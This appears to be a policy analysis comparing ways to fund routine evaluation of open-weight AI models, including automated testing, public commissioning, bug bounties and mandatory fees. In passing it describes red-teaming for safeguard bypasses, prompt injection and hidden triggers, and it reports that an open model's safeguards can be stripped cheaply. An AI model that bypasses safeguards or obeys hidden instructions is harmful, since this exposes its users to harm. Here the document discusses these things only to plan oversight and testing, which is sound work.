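Even five assessments would leave most new models unchecked. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, about 28 a year. It proposes four evaluation practices suited to open weights. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

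Assessing 28 model families a year would cost $2.8 million at the assumed price. Using six evaluators instead of three would raise the total to $4.3 million, which is less than Alpha-Omega gave out in 2025. That is a minimum, because a family can contain several models and thousands of people may fine-tune them. Still, companies that already support software security could easily afford these assessments.

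### A free automated testing service

The unspent $50,000 would pay for the computing to repeat the British cyberattack tests at least 55 times at the GLM-5.2 price. This low cost makes a free automated service like Google's OSS-Fuzz attractive. Such a service could download each new release and its most popular fine-tuned versions, run the same tests on them all and publish the results. The developers wouldn't have to cooperate, so a model from China would be tested the same way as one from Germany, and a company could compare the results before choosing a model.

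In a small proposal on the funding site Manifund, the applicants ask for $13,400 over three or four months to extend a public safety index from one open-weight model to more than twenty, or at most $670 a model. They would test, among other things, how easily users can get a model to bypass its safeguards and whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. They write that the method needs further work. $670 can't pay for much expert reading, but judging by this budget, the automated part could cost very little.

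Recognising failures will cost more. A fuzzer can detect a crash automatically, but someone has to judge whether medical advice is bad. The service could use another AI model as the judge. If that judge wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, testing 20 models on 3,000 questions each would produce about 600 false alarms. A doctor could sort those in 20 hours at two minutes each, but would need 200 hours if the service tested ten fine-tuned versions in place of each model. The doctor's review would not catch bad answers that the judge had missed.

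Published questions also stop being a reliable test once they get into training data, as happened by accident with Soofi S. The service would have to keep some questions private and replace them regularly, which takes permanent staff. Companies seem more willing to donate computing time than to fund staff. For instance, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits to people doing safety research on open-weight models. Credits like these could pay for running the tests but not for people to write new questions.

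OSS-Fuzz depends on Google continuing to pay for it. A cloud company could sponsor a similar service for models. But some of the largest cloud companies develop models themselves, so someone other than the sponsor should choose the tests and publish the results.

### Evaluators in residence

Alpha-Omega concluded that its most lasting results came from making security one suitable person's job. A fund could similarly pay for an evaluator to work at a model developer or a hosting site such as Hugging Face.

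An evaluator working at a developer can test a model before release, look at the training data and ask for changes while the developer still has the only copy. This makes the findings easier to act on than under any other arrangement. It would suit small developers with little money for testing, such as the Soofi consortium. But evaluators would be judging the work of people they see every day, and the developer could end the arrangement after a bad report. A contract that guarantees publication would help, and *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) recommends agreeing on publication before there are any findings to suppress. Foreign developers would have to invite the evaluator in, which DeepSeek and Alibaba seem unlikely to do.

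An evaluator at a model host could check models from any country, see which ones people download and modify, and put warnings where users will read them. It could also usefully fill in gaps like the unfinished entry on quality standards on Soofi S's page. However, the evaluator couldn't retrain the models, and the host may not want to annoy the developers who bring it visitors.

One person can't do much alone in either place. At a week per model, an evaluator would check perhaps 45 of Hugging Face's 200,000 text models in a year. The money may also not last, since PHP's grant covered only six months.

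### Public commissioning

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues for public funding. It treats tests of advanced AI as a public good, like the measurement standards that national laboratories maintain, and calls for institutes with legal protection from the companies they evaluate. These institutes would publish their methods, report regularly, and recruit and pay expert evaluators.

The American and British institutes already test foreign models, but mainly the most advanced ones. A public body could instead commission reliability tests of the models that hospitals, schools and government offices use most. The Sovereign Tech Fund's criteria would suit this quite well, since they favour widely used technology that important sectors rely on and that nobody else looks after.

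The German fund's present rules probably fit test software better than testing. Other projects can build on an open-source set of medical questions and the code to run them, while writing a report on one model doesn't maintain any software. The fund's contracts are also slow to arrange, but if one contract covered every major release over two years, the testers wouldn't have to apply again for each release.

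Taxes can provide recurring funding, but political priorities change. Özcan and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 order on AI set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers, and that President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A month later, the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Neither change was a budget cut, but a new government could give a public tester of ordinary models a different job.

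A government may also have an interest in the result. Germany's economics ministry set up the Sovereign Tech Fund and paid for Soofi. The US government has tested several Chinese models and wants American ones to succeed. There is no obvious sign that this distorted its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluators chose the tests in advance, a precaution any public tester could easily copy.

### Bug bounties and red-teaming prizes

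A bug bounty pays outsiders for each new flaw they report, so the funder owes no rewards if they find nothing, whereas an audit must be paid for either way. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, by Ellis and Bollampalli, examines how well bounties work for open-source software. It draws on 22 interviews with open-source participants in 2024, older interviews about bounties, and 980 public reports from the Internet Bug Bounty, a program in which companies paid for flaws found in shared software such as curl and the web framework Django.

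Several maintainers were enthusiastic about bug bounties. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said that bounties had found more vulnerabilities in it than audits had, at a far lower cost. The Stack later reported that curl's bounty program had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 per vulnerability.

That price doesn't include the maintainers' time. HackerOne, which hosted the Internet Bug Bounty, left projects to sort the reports themselves. Ellis and Bollampalli doubt that outsiders could do this, because it takes close knowledge of the code. They advise projects to adopt good security practices before adding a bounty, because otherwise people hoping for quick money will send maintainers too many poor reports. Bounties also attract few repeat contributors. Of the 340 people with a successful report, 208 (61%) had only one.

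The paper's recommendation to aim bounties at mature projects that are slow to identify flaws has weaker support than its other recommendations. The paper measured how long projects took to notice vulnerabilities that were already public, but bounties normally pay for flaws that nobody has reported.

Their warning about low-quality reports proved correct at curl, where a flood of them led Stenberg to end the rewards. The Internet Bug Bounty has also paused payouts. It had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20% to repairs, and HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between the two, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Projects that relied on its money could then no longer offer rewards. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the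 project had paid rewards through the programme since 2016 and has no budget of its own for them.

OpenAI has tried using prizes to fund checks of an open-weight model. On 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, it offered a total of $500,000 to people who found new problems in the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Teams had 21 days to enter, and ten winners would receive $50,000 each, according to the news site Turkmenportal. The contest attracted over 5,900 participants, and MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that one of the centre's researchers and his team finished in the top 20 of more than 600. The team studied general weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's own reasoning.

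OpenAI's red-teaming prize drew more than 600 attempts for the price of five release assessments, or about $830 or less per attempt. The cost per attempt was this low because roughly 590 of them won nothing. A prize like this is a good way to collect unusual ideas but a poor way to pay for routine checks. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that it rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, so nobody could win by checking whether last year's flaws had come back. OpenAI also chose the model and supplied some of the judges. Because the weights were already public, the findings could mainly help OpenAI with its next model.

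Judging reports about a model is harder than judging most software reports, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a question produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, a judge who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answers. A bounty would need a rule for how often a failure must occur to qualify, and someone would have to rerun every entry.

Rewards for getting past an open-weight model's safeguards may do little good, because Nobel and colleagues say a determined attacker can remove those safeguards for less than $200. A bounty would do more good if it paid for reports of flaws that hurt the model's own users, such as bad medical advice or a hidden trigger. Part of each reward could go to whoever builds a filter or a reusable test for the flaw, much as the Internet Bug Bounty gave projects a share of its rewards.

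### Fees on developers or large users

A compulsory fee prevents free-riding, since no company can wait for others to pay. But developers shouldn't hire their own examiners. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may start approving whatever they see, as it says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes paying testers from a common fund. Companies would pay mandatory fees into the fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay a tester for each company. A public oversight body would decide which testers are qualified. Neither the companies nor the testers would have any say in running the fund, so a tester couldn't win more work by being lenient.

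One of the proposal's precedents is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies and charges mandatory fees. It is only a partial precedent, because those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Another option in the proposal is a trust that leading AI companies would pay into, but one of the proposal's examples of such a trust still needs periodic top-ups from Meta.

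A flat fee on developers of open-weight models would be trivial for Meta but could stop a university from publishing a model, so the fee would have to rise with the developer's income. Any fee would also be hard to collect from foreign developers. The United States could charge DeepSeek for services it sells there, but has little power to charge a company that only puts a free file online.

Fees on users avoid the second problem, because a bank would pay the same wherever its model was developed. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions companies in high-stakes or regulated sectors as possible payers. If 1,000 banks, insurers and hospitals each paid $1,300 a year, the fees would match the Core Infrastructure Initiative's initial annual income.

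Regulators already know who these organisations are. They could also ask each one which models it uses, giving the fund some of the information it needs to decide which models to check. Firms that don't use open-weight models would object to paying. But if the regulator exempted them, firms that do use them would have a reason to hide it.

Insurers might pay as well, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. When a boiler explodes, the loss and its owner are obvious, but harm from a model's bad advice may be hard to trace, so insurers might learn too slowly which checks are worth paying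 for.

Buyers can impose a kind of user fee without any new law. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* recommends that funders make independent evaluation a condition of every grant, loan and purchase contract for an AI system, and include the cost in the system's budget. Each new project then brings in more money for evaluation, and the buyer can insist on changes before paying. But the paper calls for evaluating a system's effects on people, not just the model. This is sensible for the buyer, but results from one clinic may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another. Buyers could set aside part of the budget for shared tests, which would fit the paper's advice to fund open tools that aren't tied to one vendor.

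*Frontier AI Auditing* supports exploring payment by insurers and regulators but says there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Most of the case for fees therefore depends on experience in other industries.

### Has anyone proposed extending the software funds?

The closest effort so far is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which began in July 2026 and builds on OpenSSF and Akrites. It has more than 100 partners, including the Linux Foundation and the model developers Mistral and Cohere, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Most of its announced work concerns software. Partners are contributing tools for finding vulnerabilities, controlling what AI agents may do, and storing weights in a format that can't run hidden code when someone loads the file.

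NVIDIA also asks companies and governments to invest in shared evaluation frameworks and tools for attacking models to find their weaknesses. These could easily include tests of behaviour, but NVIDIA's announcement gives no budget for them. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) gives no budget either, although it says that AI now needs the practices that made open-source software more secure. According to AWS, the $12.5 million that the foundation raised in March 2026 is also for software projects.

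No one seems to have published a plan for OpenSSF, Alpha-Omega or the Sovereign Tech Fund to pay for routine tests of model behaviour. Alpha-Omega would have to change its rules first, because models like Llama 3.2 don't have the kind of open-source licence it requires. OpenSSF could start more easily by adapting its best-practices badge to models, perhaps with Paskov and colleagues' four practices as criteria. A badge wouldn't pay for any tests, but it would show users which developers had done them.

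AI companies have also paid outsiders to work on tests. In 2024, Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* offered organisations money to develop new ones. Anthropic set the priorities, and assessments for its own AI Safety Levels were among the highest. A fund for open-weight models could reuse any of these tests that became public, but it would still need money to run them on every release.

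### How the funding models compare

None of these arrangements does well on all five tests, and the results often depend on who runs them:

| Funding model | Does the money recur? | Is the checker independent? | Who chooses the models? | Who can act on the findings? | Does it reach foreign models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium fund | Until the pledges expire | Yes, if users pay and developers don't | Donors, unless they give up the choice | Members and other users | Yes, if the fund selects them |
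| Free automated service | While the sponsor is willing | Yes, unless a developer controls the tests | The operator | Users choosing between models | Yes |
| Evaluator at a developer | For one contract at a time | Partly | The fund and the developer | The developer, before release | Only by invitation |
| Evaluator at a host | For one contract at a time | Mostly | The evaluator and the host | Users who read the warnings | Yes |
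| Public commissioning | Usually, but priorities change | Yes, unless the state also funds the model | The government | Public bodies and other users | Yes |
| Bounties and prizes | Rarely | Depends on the judges | The funder | Mostly the developer, in its next model | Yes, if the funder selects them |
| Fees on developers | Yes, if the law requires them | Yes, if a separate body assigns the testers | The law and the fund's administrator | The developer | Hard to collect |
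| Fees on large users | Yes, by law or with each contract | Yes | The regulator or the buyer | The users who paid | Yes |
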